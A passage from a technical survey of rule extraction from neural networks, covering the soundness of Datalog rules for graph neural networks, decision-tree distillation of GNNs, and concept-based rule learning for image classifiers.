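|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 70.3% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| NELL | 77.5% | 63.3% | 79.7% |
| WordNet | 81.7% | 82.2% | 76.2% |

The GNN's mistakes were mostly omissions. On Freebase its precision was at least 98.5%, but it found only 33% to 41% of the missing facts, largely because many of them connect objects that don't occur together in the input. When tested only on pairs that do occur together, it found 70% to 80%. That figure measures how well the network learned what it could represent, and isn't comparable with the other systems' results.

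Extracting the complete program would have taken too long, so they extracted only the rules with one or two body literals, leaving out any that followed from shorter ones. One such rule was `sibling(X, Y) ← sibling(Y, X)`. These short rules missed few of the network's predictions, and recall dropped by only 1.6% on average. The WordNet datasets yielded between 22 and 74 rules each, which a person could read in an afternoon, but the largest Freebase dataset yielded over 90,000. All of those rules are sound, but a list that long explains very little to a human reader.

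The researchers also checked AnyBURL's rules against their networks. AnyBURL had found 2,812 rules on the smallest Freebase dataset. On the test data, 1,371 of these derived only facts that the network also predicted. Of the 2,812 rules, 252 had the right tree shape, and 72 of those were sound on all datasets.

### Sums need rules that count

In most GNNs, each node adds up its neighbours' vectors. If the pantry network does this with the same threshold of 2, a room next to two kitchens also counts as a pantry. Merging the two kitchens into one lowers the room's score from 2 to 1 and removes the prediction, so the second property fails.

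As with DRUM, Datalog can describe this network only with the help of inequalities. Besides the rule above, the network obeys

`pantry(X) ← next_to(X, Y), kitchen(Y), next_to(X, Z), kitchen(Z), Y ≠ Z`

and the same rule with `dining_room` in place of `kitchen`. These three rules are sound and complete. Testing a rule now takes one run for each way in which its variables could coincide. Without the condition Y ≠ Z, the rule about kitchens passes when y and z are different rooms and fails when they are the same one.

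It is less obvious why a finite program should always exist. A node can have any number of neighbours, and a sum over all of them can grow without limit, while a rule mentions a fixed number of objects. The 2023 paper's answer is that a prediction needs only enough neighbours to reach the threshold. If the smallest non-zero weight is w and the smallest non-zero value a neighbour can have is ε, each relevant neighbour adds at least w × ε. In a one-layer network, at most

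(threshold − smallest bias) / (w × ε)

of them are needed, rounded up. For the pantry network, this is (2 − 0) / (1 × 1) = 2. A third kitchen would raise the score but couldn't change the answer. Wang and colleagues rely on the same fact when they stop counting matches in DRUM.

In deeper networks, ε is the smallest non-zero value that an earlier layer can produce. There may be infinitely many such values, so Tena Cucala and colleagues had to show that an algorithm can list them in increasing order and always reach the one it needs. They proved that the equivalent program is computable but left a practical extractor to future work. One would be hard to build because there are so many candidate rules, even for the pantry network. Finding that network's three rules would mean searching at least 24,024 candidate bodies for each head, since the general limit allows a body to mention up to six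 neighbours, each with any combination of three labels.

For max aggregation, they also proved the converse, that every Datalog program made of tree-shaped rules about single objects has an equivalent monotonic GNN.

### Unbounded channels

Ordinary training produces negative weights, so the proofs above no longer apply. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) examines this case in R-GCNs that sum over neighbours. The R-GCN is one of the most popular GNNs for this kind of data.

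Each output channel can be analysed separately. A channel is one position in the network's vectors, and each output channel corresponds to one predicate. Some channels may be monotonic even if the network as a whole isn't. For example, a channel is safe if no negative weight affects it, directly or through earlier layers. The usual test then works for rules with that channel's predicate in the head.

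A channel is unbounded if we can push its value below the threshold by adding enough facts of the right kind. Suppose the pantry network also has a weight of −0.001 for bedrooms and its threshold is 1.5. A room next to a kitchen and a dining room scores 2. If it is also next to n bedrooms, it scores 2 − 0.001n, which falls below 1.5 once n reaches 501. The pantry rule still applies to that room, but the network no longer outputs `pantry`, so the rule is unsound. No other rule with `pantry` as its head can be sound for this network either, because we can satisfy every condition in its body and then add bedrooms until the score is too low.

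In a network with several layers, the extra facts may have to act through intermediate nodes. The researchers looked for a combination of labels and a sequence of edge colours whose effect is negative after passing through all the layers. One such combination proves that a channel is unbounded. Trying every combination would take too long, so they tested 1,000 random ones for each network.

In R-GCNs trained in the usual way, every output channel was unbounded on every dataset. This included datasets that should have been easy, which the researchers made with LogInfer, a framework that applies known rules to existing data and adds the conclusions. On one WordNet dataset with many conclusions from rules of the form `s(X, Y) ← r(X, Y)`, the R-GCN reached 99.66% accuracy but had no sound rules. When the researchers set negative weights to zero throughout training, the network reached 99.67%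 accuracy, and 98% of the rules used to create the dataset were sound for it.

The example with 501 bedrooms suggests interpreting this result cautiously. The network gives the same answers as the pantry rule on every house anyone is likely to build, and the rule is unsound only because soundness covers every possible dataset. An unbounded channel might cause an error after one extra fact or after a million, and the result doesn't distinguish between these cases. Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness as future work.

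### Trading accuracy for sound rules

As a compromise, they also tried setting the smallest weights to zero after each pass through the training data, until more than a chosen share of the output channels could no longer decrease when facts were added. The table shows the results on a WordNet dataset that mixed ordinary planted rules with rules containing negation, such as "T holds between X and Y if R does and Y has no S".

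| Training | Accuracy | Unbounded channels | Planted rules without negation that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 89.0% | 100% | 0% |
| More than 0% of channels monotonic | 79.5% | 91% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 73% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 45% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 0% | 52% |

On this dataset, just the first step toward sound rules lowers accuracy by almost ten points and yields none of the planted rules. However, the researchers designed the dataset to have this effect. For the rules with negation, they chose false test facts that a network would wrongly accept if it had learned the rule without its negative condition, which is the only version a monotonic network can learn.

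The restriction improved accuracy on the standard benchmarks. On NELL, accuracy rose with each tighter restriction, from 60.4% with none to 91.9% with no negative weights. Part of this gain may come from a poor baseline. The researchers chose each network's threshold on validation data, but the network could predict few of the facts in that data, so the choice was unreliable.

### Averages dilute the evidence

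Many GNNs average over each node's neighbours. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) examines which rules can be sound for such networks when their weights are non-negative.

Some of these networks have no equivalent in first-order logic. For example, a single layer with one label, `red`, might compute the mean of `red` over a node's neighbours and apply a threshold of 0.5, so that it outputs `red` for a node if at least half of its neighbours are red. First-order logic can express "at least three neighbours are red", but no first-order formula expresses "at least half" for every number of neighbours. Finding a sound and complete program is therefore not always possible, and Morris and Horrocks looked only for sound rules.

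The rules considered here have bodies that combine labels and links using "and", "or", "some neighbour" and "at least n neighbours". Adding facts never stops such a rule from applying, but it can stop the network from making a prediction. In the pantry example with averages, adding a door to a corridor lowers the score from 1 to 0.67, below the threshold of 1.

From this they derived a severe limit. If a rule that requires a kitchen next door is sound, it remains sound when "some neighbour is a kitchen" is replaced with "there is some neighbour". Suppose we add more and more unlabelled rooms next door. The rule still applies, so the network must still output its head, but the kitchen's share of the average shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the network's score is no higher than it would be with a single unlabelled room next door. The score with that single room must therefore also reach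 the threshold, so the network would make the same prediction without a kitchen.

Repeating this step removes every condition on the neighbours except that they exist. Whenever a rule from this family is sound, everything it derives also follows from a set of sound rules whose bodies mention only the labels of X and whether X has any neighbour along a given relation. A mean network might recognise every real pantry, but no sound rule of this kind can explain why by referring to the kitchen.

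### Testing a rule with one run

One run of the network is enough to check each of these simple rules. The dataset for that run contains one object a with the labels from the rule's body, and a single blank neighbour b along each relation that the body mentions. The rule is sound if and only if the output contains its head for a.

Here is a made-up two-layer network that decides who is a professor. Its first layer gives each person a value h, which is 0.5 for everyone plus another 0.5 for students. Its second layer computes

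score = 0.4 × (1 if the person is a researcher, otherwise 0) + the mean of h over the people they advise

and the threshold is 0.8. Three candidate rules give these results:

| Body of the rule for `professor(X)` | Dataset | Score for a | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `researcher(X), advises(X, Y)` | `researcher(a)`, `advises(a, b)` | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | yes |
| `advises(X, Y)` | `advises(a, b)` | 0.5 | no |
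| `researcher(X)` | `researcher(a)` | 0.4 | no |

The first rule is sound because h is never below 0.5, so no number of extra advisees can bring the average below 0.5 either.

The single run isn't enough for rules that mention a neighbour's labels. With the body `advises(X, Y), student(Y)`, the dataset is `advises(a, b)` and `student(b)`, and `a` scores 1. But if `a` also advises someone with no labels, the mean falls to 0.75 and the model no longer makes the prediction.

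There are δ × 2^(δ + r) simple rules to check, where δ is the number of labels and r the number of relations in the graph. Each label and relation is either in the body or not, which gives 2^(δ + r) bodies, and any of the δ labels can be the head. Morris and Horrocks incorrectly give the exponent as δ × r. For WordNet, with 11 labels and 4 relations, they report 360,448 rules, which is 11 × 2¹⁵, whereas their printed formula would give about 190 trillion. The correct count still at least doubles with each added label or relation, and on some datasets they could search only the shortest rules.

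### The rules the mean networks obeyed

LUBM describes made-up universities, and the task is to predict each object's type. On the other datasets, the task is to predict links. Each network was trained five times with different random seeds, and the rule counts are averages over those runs. The counts exclude rules with an empty body and rules that follow from shorter ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy, any weights | Accuracy, non-negative weights | Sound rules | Longest body checked |
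|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 4 |
| WordNet with planted hierarchy rules | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 | all |
| WordNet with planted symmetry rules | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | all |
| WordNet with planted rules, some with negation | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | all |
| Freebase (FB237v1) | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 1 |
| WordNet (WN18RRv1) | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | all |
| NELL (NELLv1) | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 2 |

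Non-negative weights again reduced accuracy a lot on the data with negation, and moderately on LUBM. Accuracy rose on the other five datasets. The gain on Freebase came with a fall in precision from 95.4% to 75.4% and a rise in recall from 39.3% to 64.8%.

Some of the sound rules make no sense. On average, two on LUBM and 29 on Freebase had an empty body, which means that the network predicts the head for everything. According to these rules, for example, every object in the university data is a publication, and any two things that appear together in Freebase are siblings. An accuracy of 91.5% does not reveal such rules, and finding them is the paper's best argument for checking soundness.

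The restriction on the weights probably produced such rules, at least on LUBM. Morris and Horrocks explain that publications there have no incoming edges, so a publication gets no information from its neighbours. A network with non-negative weights gives its lowest score to a blank object. For the network to recognise publications at all, that lowest score must pass the threshold, and then every other object passes too. Negative weights would have let the network learn that something is a publication unless other evidence marks it as a person or a course.

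The search found almost no sound rules on NELL, but it stopped at two conditions, so longer sound rules may exist. The result for planted symmetry rules is stranger, because the network classified every test fact correctly but had almost no sound rules. In 2024, all the planted symmetry rules had been sound for sum networks with non-negative weights. Morris and Horrocks attribute the difference to their theorem, which they extend to link prediction: sound rules there can only have the form `r(X, Y) ← s(X, Y), t(X, Y), …`, with the variables always in the same order.

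### Graphs that the encoding never produces

That extension doesn't hold. The theorem relies on a node having many neighbours of one colour, so that blank ones can dilute the average. In the link-prediction encoding, the pair (a, b) has exactly one neighbour along the colour for reversed pairs, (b, a), so the mean is that neighbour's value and can't be diluted.

For example, a one-layer network can score r for each pair by taking the mean of r over the reversed pairs, with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 1. This network outputs r(a, b) exactly when the data contain r(b, a), so `r(X, Y) ← r(Y, X)` is sound and complete for it, although the variables change order. The rule is unsound over all possible graphs, but the encoding produces only some of them. The published search tested only rules of the simple form, so it could not have found a symmetry rule even if every such rule were sound for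 the trained networks. This may also explain the zero for WN18RRv1.

The 2024 result on unbounded channels has a similar gap for link prediction. Its proof adds many neighbours along a sequence of colours, but the search as described draws those colours at random, including sequences that the encoding can't produce. A network with many negative weights probably also has a workable sequence for each channel, so the conclusion may well hold, but it needs to be checked using only graphs that the encoding can produce.

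### Explaining one prediction at a time

Morris and Horrocks also show how to explain any single prediction of a mean network with a sound rule. The rule describes everything around the object, out to as many steps as the network has layers, and specifies how many neighbours there are. For the pantry, the rule would require that the room is next to a kitchen and a dining room and has at most two neighbours. The limit on neighbours prevents dilution, but it also takes the rule outside Datalog, because a new fact can stop the rule from applying.

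On LUBM these rules had 25 conditions on average. The researchers cut the average to 11 by first checking whether a simple sound rule gave the same prediction. Out of 1,990 correct predictions, only about 22 had no simple explanation. One of the longest rules, for the prediction that a certain department is a department, had 1,914 conditions. It also limits the number of neighbours, which makes it unlikely to apply to any other department.

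### What the guarantee costs

Max aggregation with non-negative weights looks like the best trade-off for someone free to choose the network. It has a sound and complete Datalog program, and in the 2025 experiments it was about as accurate as the other non-negative networks. It scored 91.6% on LUBM (mean 91.5%, sum 91.0%) and 75.8% on Freebase (mean 71.8%, sum 73.8%). Morris and Horrocks also suggest using max or sum rather than mean aggregation when provable soundness matters.

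The drawback of non-negative weights is that no fact can count against a prediction, which would be unacceptable in some fields. A network that recommends a drug must be able to change its output when the records show an allergy. With non-negative weights, it can do so only if the data include a positive label such as "no known allergies". The rules must also be tree-shaped, which excludes the mother-in-law rule under the published encoding.

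Researchers make this choice before training, as they do when choosing MMDRUM over DRUM. Setting an existing network's negative weights to zero would produce a different network, and the extracted rules would describe the new network rather than the original. For unrestricted GNNs already in use, the methods are mostly limited to showing that a proposed rule is unsound. Researchers can distil such a network into decision trees to get readable rules, but those rules come without a proof of soundness.

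## Decision trees distilled from graph neural networks

Distillation means training a simpler model to imitate a larger one. TREPAN distils a network into a decision tree, but the tree's tests can refer only to the columns of a single row. Relations are easier to include with a graph neural network, because each layer updates every node in the same simple way, from its own vector and those of its neighbours. An extractor can therefore fit one tree per layer, with tests that count neighbours.

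Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, took this approach with trained GNNs that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. Their method works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Make a table with a row for every node of every training graph. For each feature, the columns record whether the node has it, how many of its neighbours have it, and the total for the node and its neighbours together.
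2. Record the vector that the network computes for each node at this layer, and fit an ordinary decision tree that predicts these vectors from the table.
3. Group leaves with similar predictions, and make each group a new true-or-false feature of the nodes.
4. Add the new features to the table and go on to the next layer.

The last tree predicts the network's output for the whole graph, so its tests count nodes anywhere in the graph. One such test is "more than 12 nodes have feature P".

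The method starts with each leaf as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest predictions until one group is left. For a tree with k leaves, this gives 2k − 1 groups to add as features, rather than all 2ᵏ possible groups, which would be too many. The final group contains every leaf, so its feature is true of every node and can be used to count all of a node's neighbours. To keep the formulas short, Pluska and colleagues limited every tree except the last to two tests per path.

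### A house with four rooms

The graph and the final formula in this example come from their paper, but the rooms and the network's values are invented. A house has rooms a, b, c and d, with doors between a and b, a and c, b and c, and b and d. Rooms a and d are bedrooms.

| Room | Bedrooms next door | Network's value after layer 1 | P | Neighbours with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.9 | true | 1 |
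| b | 2 | 0.7 | true | 2 |
| c | 1 | 0.1 | false | 2 |
| d | 0 | 0.9 | true | 1 |

Suppose the first tree can use only the number of bedrooms next door. The best first test is "more than 0", which separates a and d from the others. The test "more than 1" then separates b from c. The three leaves predict 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. The closest two predictions are 0.9 and 0.7, so the method merges their leaves into a new feature P, which means "the number of bedrooms next door is not exactly one".

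The second tree can now count neighbours with P. If it tests for more than one, it picks out b and c. We can write the two trees together as a single formula about a room v:

∃≥2 w [door(v, w) ∧ ¬∃=1 v (door(w, v) ∧ bedroom(v))]

In words, v has doors to at least two rooms that don't have exactly one bedroom next door. The symbols ∃≥2 and ∃=1 mean "there are at least two" and "there is exactly one". The formula needs only two variable names because the inner part no longer refers to the original room and can reuse v. It belongs to C², two-variable first-order logic with counting. Pluska and colleagues proved that every C² formula about one object has an equivalent stack of trees, and that every stack has an equivalent C² formula.

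In this house, the simpler test "more than 0 bedrooms next door" also picks out b and c. The learner needs other graphs to determine which test matches the network's behaviour.

C² can describe a butler's pantry, a room connected to both a kitchen and a dining room. With labelled edges, it could also express that A is somebody's mother-in-law, but not that A is the mother-in-law of B, because that requires a third variable for the daughter. The published method doesn't yet handle labelled edges, so it can't distinguish `mother` from `wife`.

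Pluska and colleagues also allow tests on proportions, such as "more than half of the neighbours are bedrooms", because many GNNs average over neighbours. First-order logic cannot express these tests.

### The trees beat the network

The researchers tested the method on three real datasets and four artificial ones. AIDS contains 2,000 molecules labelled by their activity against HIV, BZR contains 405 molecules labelled by how strongly they bind to a receptor, and PROTEINS contains 1,113 proteins, some of them enzymes. For three of the artificial datasets, they generated 1,000 random graphs with 13 nodes and labelled them with a known formula:

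- ψ₀: more than half of the nodes have a certain feature.
- ψ₁: some node has fewer than 4 or more than 9 neighbours.
- ψ₂: for more than half of the nodes, more than half of their neighbours have more than 6 neighbours.

In the fourth, BAMultiShapes, the label depends on how many of three shapes (a wheel, a house and a grid) are attached to a random graph.

The table compares a GCN, a type of GNN, with trees distilled from it. It also includes trees fitted to the true labels at every layer, without any network. All figures are averages from ten-fold cross-validation.

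| Data | Accuracy: GCN | Accuracy: distilled trees | Accuracy: trees from labels | Fidelity: distilled trees | Fidelity: trees from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 92% | 99% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| BZR | 81% | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| PROTEINS | 72% | 73% | 71% | 84% | 80% |
| ψ₀ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ψ₁ | 88% | 93% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| ψ₂ | 81% | 94% | 99% | 83% | 81% |
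| BAMultiShapes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The distilled trees were clearly more accurate than the GCN on AIDS, ψ₁ and ψ₂. The small differences in accuracy on BZR and PROTEINS were within the variation between folds. On BZR, though, the trees had a lower F1 score than the GCN (0.65 versus 0.73), with both classes weighted equally.

The trees are less impressive as explanations of the GCN. On ψ₂ they disagreed with it on 17% of graphs, and the accuracies imply that the trees were right on most of these, about 15% of all graphs. Trees fitted without the network matched it almost as well as the distilled ones. Using the network's internal vectors raised fidelity by seven points on ψ₁ and by at most four on the other datasets. A separately trained GNN of a different type agreed with the GCN more often than the distilled trees did on BZR, PROTEINS, ψ₁ and ψ₂.

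This matters less for the researchers' purpose, which was to build a readable classifier for the data with the network as a guide. They distinguish that goal from explaining the network's predictions. But trees fitted to the labels alone did about as well, so guidance from the network added little accuracy either.

### How long the formulas are

On the AIDS dataset, the whole stack reduced to a single test: whether the molecule has more than 12 atoms. This rule is over 99% accurate, and Pluska and colleagues believe that no earlier GNN or explanation method had found it. It may well reflect how the dataset was assembled more than anything about HIV. It also can't fully explain the GCN's behavior, since the GCN classified only 92% of the molecules correctly.

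One formula for BAMultiShapes classified every test graph correctly without testing for any shape directly. It puts a graph in the class "exactly two shapes" if more than 31.2% of the nodes have between 3 and 11 neighbours and more than 14 nodes have at most one neighbour. The shapes change these counts because of the way the graphs were built.

The method recovered formulas equivalent to ψ₀ and ψ₁, but the 93% average for ψ₁ implies that it did not do so in every fold. For ψ₂ it found only a more complicated approximation. The results for BZR and PROTEINS often contained more than ten trees, and the researchers left interpreting them to future work.

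### Training a network that trees can replace

Fitting a tree to a layer is difficult partly because the layer outputs vectors of arbitrary numbers, which the tree can only approximate. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus et al., 2022) avoids this problem by changing the network before training. After each layer, every node must be in one of at most ten states. The Gumbel-Softmax function chooses the state while still allowing gradient descent. Adding up the neighbours' outputs then counts how many neighbours are in each state.

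After training, the researchers run the training graphs through the network and record what goes into and comes out of each layer's update function. They fit a tree to these records and put it in the function's place. The tree can test three things:

- whether the node is in a certain state
- whether it has more than a certain number of neighbours in a state
- whether it has more neighbours in one state than in another

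First-order logic can't express the last test or a test on shares. Pluska and colleagues note that their trees can't express the last test either, even when they use tests on shares.

Because the states are restricted, each tree only has to select from a short list. Its output also has the same form as the next layer's input, so a reader can work out what each state means and use those meanings to read the next tree. However, the restriction also means that the method can't explain a GNN already trained in the usual way.

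*GraphChef* (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the system, added a comparison with an ordinary decision tree that was given only simple counts, such as how many nodes of each type a graph has and how many neighbours the nodes have. The other baseline was GIN, a standard GNN that sums over neighbours.

| Data | Ordinary tree | GIN | GraphChef, pruned | Tests before and after pruning |
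|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles (artificial) | 84% | 100% | 100% | 19 → 11 |
| BA-Shapes (artificial) | 86% | 97% | 99% | 30 → 21 |
| Reddit threads | 80% | 87% | 87% | 248 → 49 |
| Mutagenicity | 72% | 81% | 74% | 375 → 91 |
| PROTEINS | 71% | 70% | 71% | 206 → 9 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 83% | 81% | 83% | 366 → 46 |

GraphChef matched GIN on most datasets but scored seven points lower on Mutagenicity. Its ability to follow connections helped on the artificial data and on Reddit. On PROTEINS and BBBP, the ordinary tree did just as well, so these datasets provide no evidence that relational tests are useful. GraphChef's rule for PROTEINS also ignores connections. It classifies a protein as an enzyme if it has at most three sheet segments or at most eight segments of other types.

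The Reddit rule does use connections. It separates question-and-answer threads from discussions, with users as nodes. The first tree calls users with at most 3 neighbours inactive, those with 4 to 45 active, and those with more than 45 central. A thread counts as question-and-answer if it has at least 15 users of either of these kinds:

- inactive users who write with at least two central users
- active or central users who write with at most two active users

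Readable rules can also reveal shortcuts. In Tree-Cycles, the task is to find the nodes that belong to cycles attached to a binary tree. GraphChef found them by looking for neighbours that have exactly two neighbours themselves, so it did not have to trace a whole cycle. Almost no node outside a cycle has such neighbours.

Müller and colleagues don't report fidelity. Their pruning removes a test if doing so doesn't lower accuracy on the validation data, whether or not the trees still agree with the network. They found it hard to build small, accurate trees for data with hundreds or thousands of input features.

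### Checking the rule that the reader receives

A fidelity score can be misleading if it measures something other than the final explanation. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines GraphTrail, a method that writes formulas over abstract concepts and then illustrates each concept with a piece of a graph. On Mutagenicity, GraphTrail's formulas had a reported fidelity of 66%, but none of the molecular fragments it showed users was chemically valid or occurred in the data.

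LogicXGNN works on trained GNNs. It describes each node by the shape of its surroundings and by whether a few selected positions in its vector exceed certain thresholds. One decision tree finds combinations of these descriptions that predict the network's answer. Further trees translate the thresholds into input features, such as "the central atom is of type A". When Geng and colleagues measured fidelity on the final explanations, LogicXGNN scored over 20% higher on average than earlier methods. Its descriptions come from the training graphs, so a node whose surroundings have a new shape matches none of them.

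Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, argue that a node's surroundings can include irrelevant detail. They first find, for each node, a minimal set of node features that is enough to preserve the network's prediction, and then train the decision trees. They report compact, high-fidelity rules for simple graph convolution networks.

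### Why one large tree is not enough

Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, proved that distilling a whole graph computation into a single ordinary decision tree can require an exponentially large tree. Their example is the task of deciding whether a path of at most two edges connects two given nodes. A GNN-style computation can do this in a couple of rounds of passing information along edges.

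The same argument applies to the mother-in-law rule. Suppose a table has two columns for each of 20 possible daughters C, "Ann is C's mother" and "C is Bob's wife", and any combination of values can occur. Ann is not Bob's mother-in-law if, for every C, at least one of the two statements is false. Three of the four combinations for each C meet this condition, so the answer is "no" in 3²⁰ rows. For each C, the path to a "no" leaf must include a test that shows one of the statements is false. That leaves at most one untested statement per C, so the leaf covers at most 2²⁰ rows. The tree therefore needs at least (3/2)²⁰ "no" leaves, which is more than 3,300. With 100 possible daughters, it needs more than 4 × 10¹⁷.

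A list of propositional rules avoids this growth because it only has to include the conditions for a "yes" answer, while a tree also has to include the conditions for each "no".

Unrolling a computation with several rounds is even worse. Suppose each round updates a node with a tree of depth 3, and each test in that tree depends on some node's state in the previous round. Computing that state takes another tree of depth 3, so the unrolled tree has depth 9 for two rounds, 27 for three and 81 for four. A tree of depth 27 can have 134 million leaves, and one of depth 81 can have about 2 × 10²⁴.

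### A guarantee and its assumption

Le and Weber also give conditions under which distillation into a layered form is certain to work. They assume a large network has learned a computation in which each node holds one bit, which a small decision tree updates for a fixed number of rounds. The aim is to recover that tree.

Each path from the tree's root, even one that stops before a leaf, gives a condition such as "x₂ is false and x₁ is true". Running the full computation with this condition alone as the update rule gives a yes-or-no answer for every input. Le and Weber's main assumption is that, for every such path, some weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals this answer, with weights below a fixed size. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions in their activations.

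The algorithm builds candidate paths one condition at a time. It fits a weighted sum to each candidate and discards those with a poor fit. Sums with small weights can fit only a limited number of unrelated candidates, so the list stays manageable. The algorithm then assembles the remaining paths into the trees that best match the network.

The algorithm has a PAC guarantee like TREPAC's, but its running time grows with 2^(nrl), where n is the number of nodes, r the depth of the tree and l the number of rounds. Le and Weber call it efficient only when n is fixed, l is constant and the tree is shallow. In their smallest experiment, with six nodes, six rounds and trees of depth 2, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so they tested a faster approximation without the guarantee.

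At depth 2 the large network was 100% accurate, but the distilled trees reached only 74% to 76%. At depth 3 the trees reached about 90%. Testing more candidates made little difference. Support for the assumption was also weak. With a tight limit on the weights, the average error in reading the answers at depth 2 was 1.9, even though setting every weight to zero would satisfy the limit and give a squared error of at most 1.

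The recovered rules are also not first-order rules, because the theorem allows each numbered node to have its own tree. A rule may therefore apply only to node 4, for example. Le and Weber leave open whether the problem would be easier if all nodes had to share a tree, as they share weights in an ordinary GNN.

### Compared with TREPAN

| Method | Can it query new inputs? | Does it look inside the network? | Can tests mention related objects? |
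|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Yes, chosen for each node of the tree | No | No |
| Pluska and colleagues | No, training graphs only | Yes, node vectors at each layer | Yes, by counting neighbours |
| DT+GNN and GraphChef | No, training graphs only | Yes, states at each layer | Yes, by counting and comparing neighbours |
| Le and Weber | Yes, random samples | Yes, all activations | Yes, but nodes can have separate rules |

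The methods that use only training graphs may have few examples in the lower parts of a tree, which is the problem TREPAN was designed to solve. An extractor could also generate whole new graphs, as it could generate whole families for TREPAN, then run the network on them and record the output of every layer. Extra graphs would be easy to generate for ψ₂, whose 1,000 original graphs were random, but harder for molecules, which have to be plausible.

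## Deep networks on images and other raw data: naming hidden units before writing rules

The graph networks in the last section received nodes, labels and edges as input, but a network that classifies photographs receives only pixels. To extract a rule such as "it is a face if a nose is above a mouth", someone must first decide which parts of the photograph count as objects and which patterns of activity in the network count as predicates such as `nose` and `above`.

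Many tools for explaining image classifiers avoid both decisions by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives an example of what this misses. A tower has windows above one another and a bungalow has them side by side, so highlighting the windows doesn't explain how a network tells the two apart. A rule can state the difference, but only if it has predicates for windows and for "above".

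### Rules for one layer at a time

An earlier approach left the hidden units unnamed and asked only whether short rules could describe them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried to explain each unit by an m-of-n test on the units that feed into it. Their networks were convolutional, which means that the early layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The search works as follows:

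1. Choose the threshold above which the unit counts as "on". The best threshold is the one that gives the most information about the network's final answer.
2. Choose a threshold for each input to the unit in the same way, this time to give the most information about whether the unit is on. If the input's weight is negative, the condition is that the input is off.
3. Sort the inputs by the size of their weights, and try every m-of-n test on the first n inputs in the list, for every n.
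4. Keep the test with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

Sorting the inputs by weight makes the search feasible. For a unit with 25 inputs, it reduces the number of m-of-n tests to consider from about 419 million to 325.

The error is the share of inputs on which the test and the unit disagree. This measures fidelity on a sample, although the paper calls it a measure of soundness. The complexity is the logarithm of the number of literals needed to write the test as ordinary conjunctions, scaled so that the most complex possible test scores 1. The user sets β to control how much complexity counts against a test.

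One of their examples is a first-layer unit that looks at a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in small pictures of clothing. The search found three tests for it as β increased:

| Test | Literals when written out | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 13% |

The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they are probably fractions with a stray percent sign, because its text also gives an error of 0.013% for a layer whose accuracy in a table is 98.7%. If they are fractions, the 5-of-13 test is the best choice when β is below about 0.05, and the single condition is best when β is above about 0.63.

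Results varied by layer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the last hidden layer, with 128 units, was the hardest to match, and even complex tests left substantial errors. The output layer was much easier: tests with an average complexity of 0.06, about that of a 3-of-9 test, matched its units 98.7% of the time. Removing the penalty on complexity raised this to 99.6%, but writing out a typical test would then take around 10²⁷ literals. For comparison, a rule that always outputs "no" would be correct about 90% of the time for a unit that responds to one digit in ten.

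The results for one type of network are unclear. Its hidden layers were trained first, as an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it), and its output layer was trained separately afterwards. The abstract lists that output layer among the highly explainable ones, but the results section reports that no test, however complex, was accurate for it.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also slightly altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified all of them. The extracted rules still classified 376 correctly, which may make them useful as a defence. But the rules therefore disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of these images, so their high fidelity on ordinary digits doesn't carry over.

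The rules for different layers can't be combined directly, because the same unit can have different thresholds in different rules. Even with common thresholds, errors would accumulate from layer to layer. Every literal also has the form "unit 96 is above 0.0004", which doesn't describe digits or clothes in terms a reader can understand.

### Finding the nose first

Rabold and colleagues chose the names first and then looked for them in the network. Their Picasso dataset consists of face collages, half with the eyes, nose and mouth in the right places and half with those parts swapped. They trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, to tell the two kinds apart, and all three were more than 99% accurate.

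The next step was concept analysis, a search for human concepts in a network's activations. For `nose`, the researchers used images with the nose marked to train a linear classifier. The classifier predicted, from the activations at each position in a hidden layer, whether that position lay over the nose. They did the same for `mouth` and `eyes`, and used whichever layer worked best for each concept.

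The program then turns these judgements into facts. It takes the largest connected region for the nose and the mouth, and the two largest for the eyes, and finds the centre of each. Part A is `top_of` part B if its centre is higher and the sideways distance is at most twice the vertical distance. An image might produce these facts:

`contains(img7, p1)`, `isa(p1, nose)`, `contains(img7, p2)`, `isa(p2, mouth)`, `top_of(p1, p2)`

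Finally, Aleph searches for rules that separate the images the network called faces from those it did not. It received 100 examples, 50 from each side, chosen because the network was least certain about them. This is the rule for VGG16:

`face(F) ← contains(F, A), isa(A, nose), contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B), contains(F, C), top_of(C, A)`

In words, F is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. The rule is relational because A, B and C stand for parts of the image, wherever they are, and `top_of` connects them.

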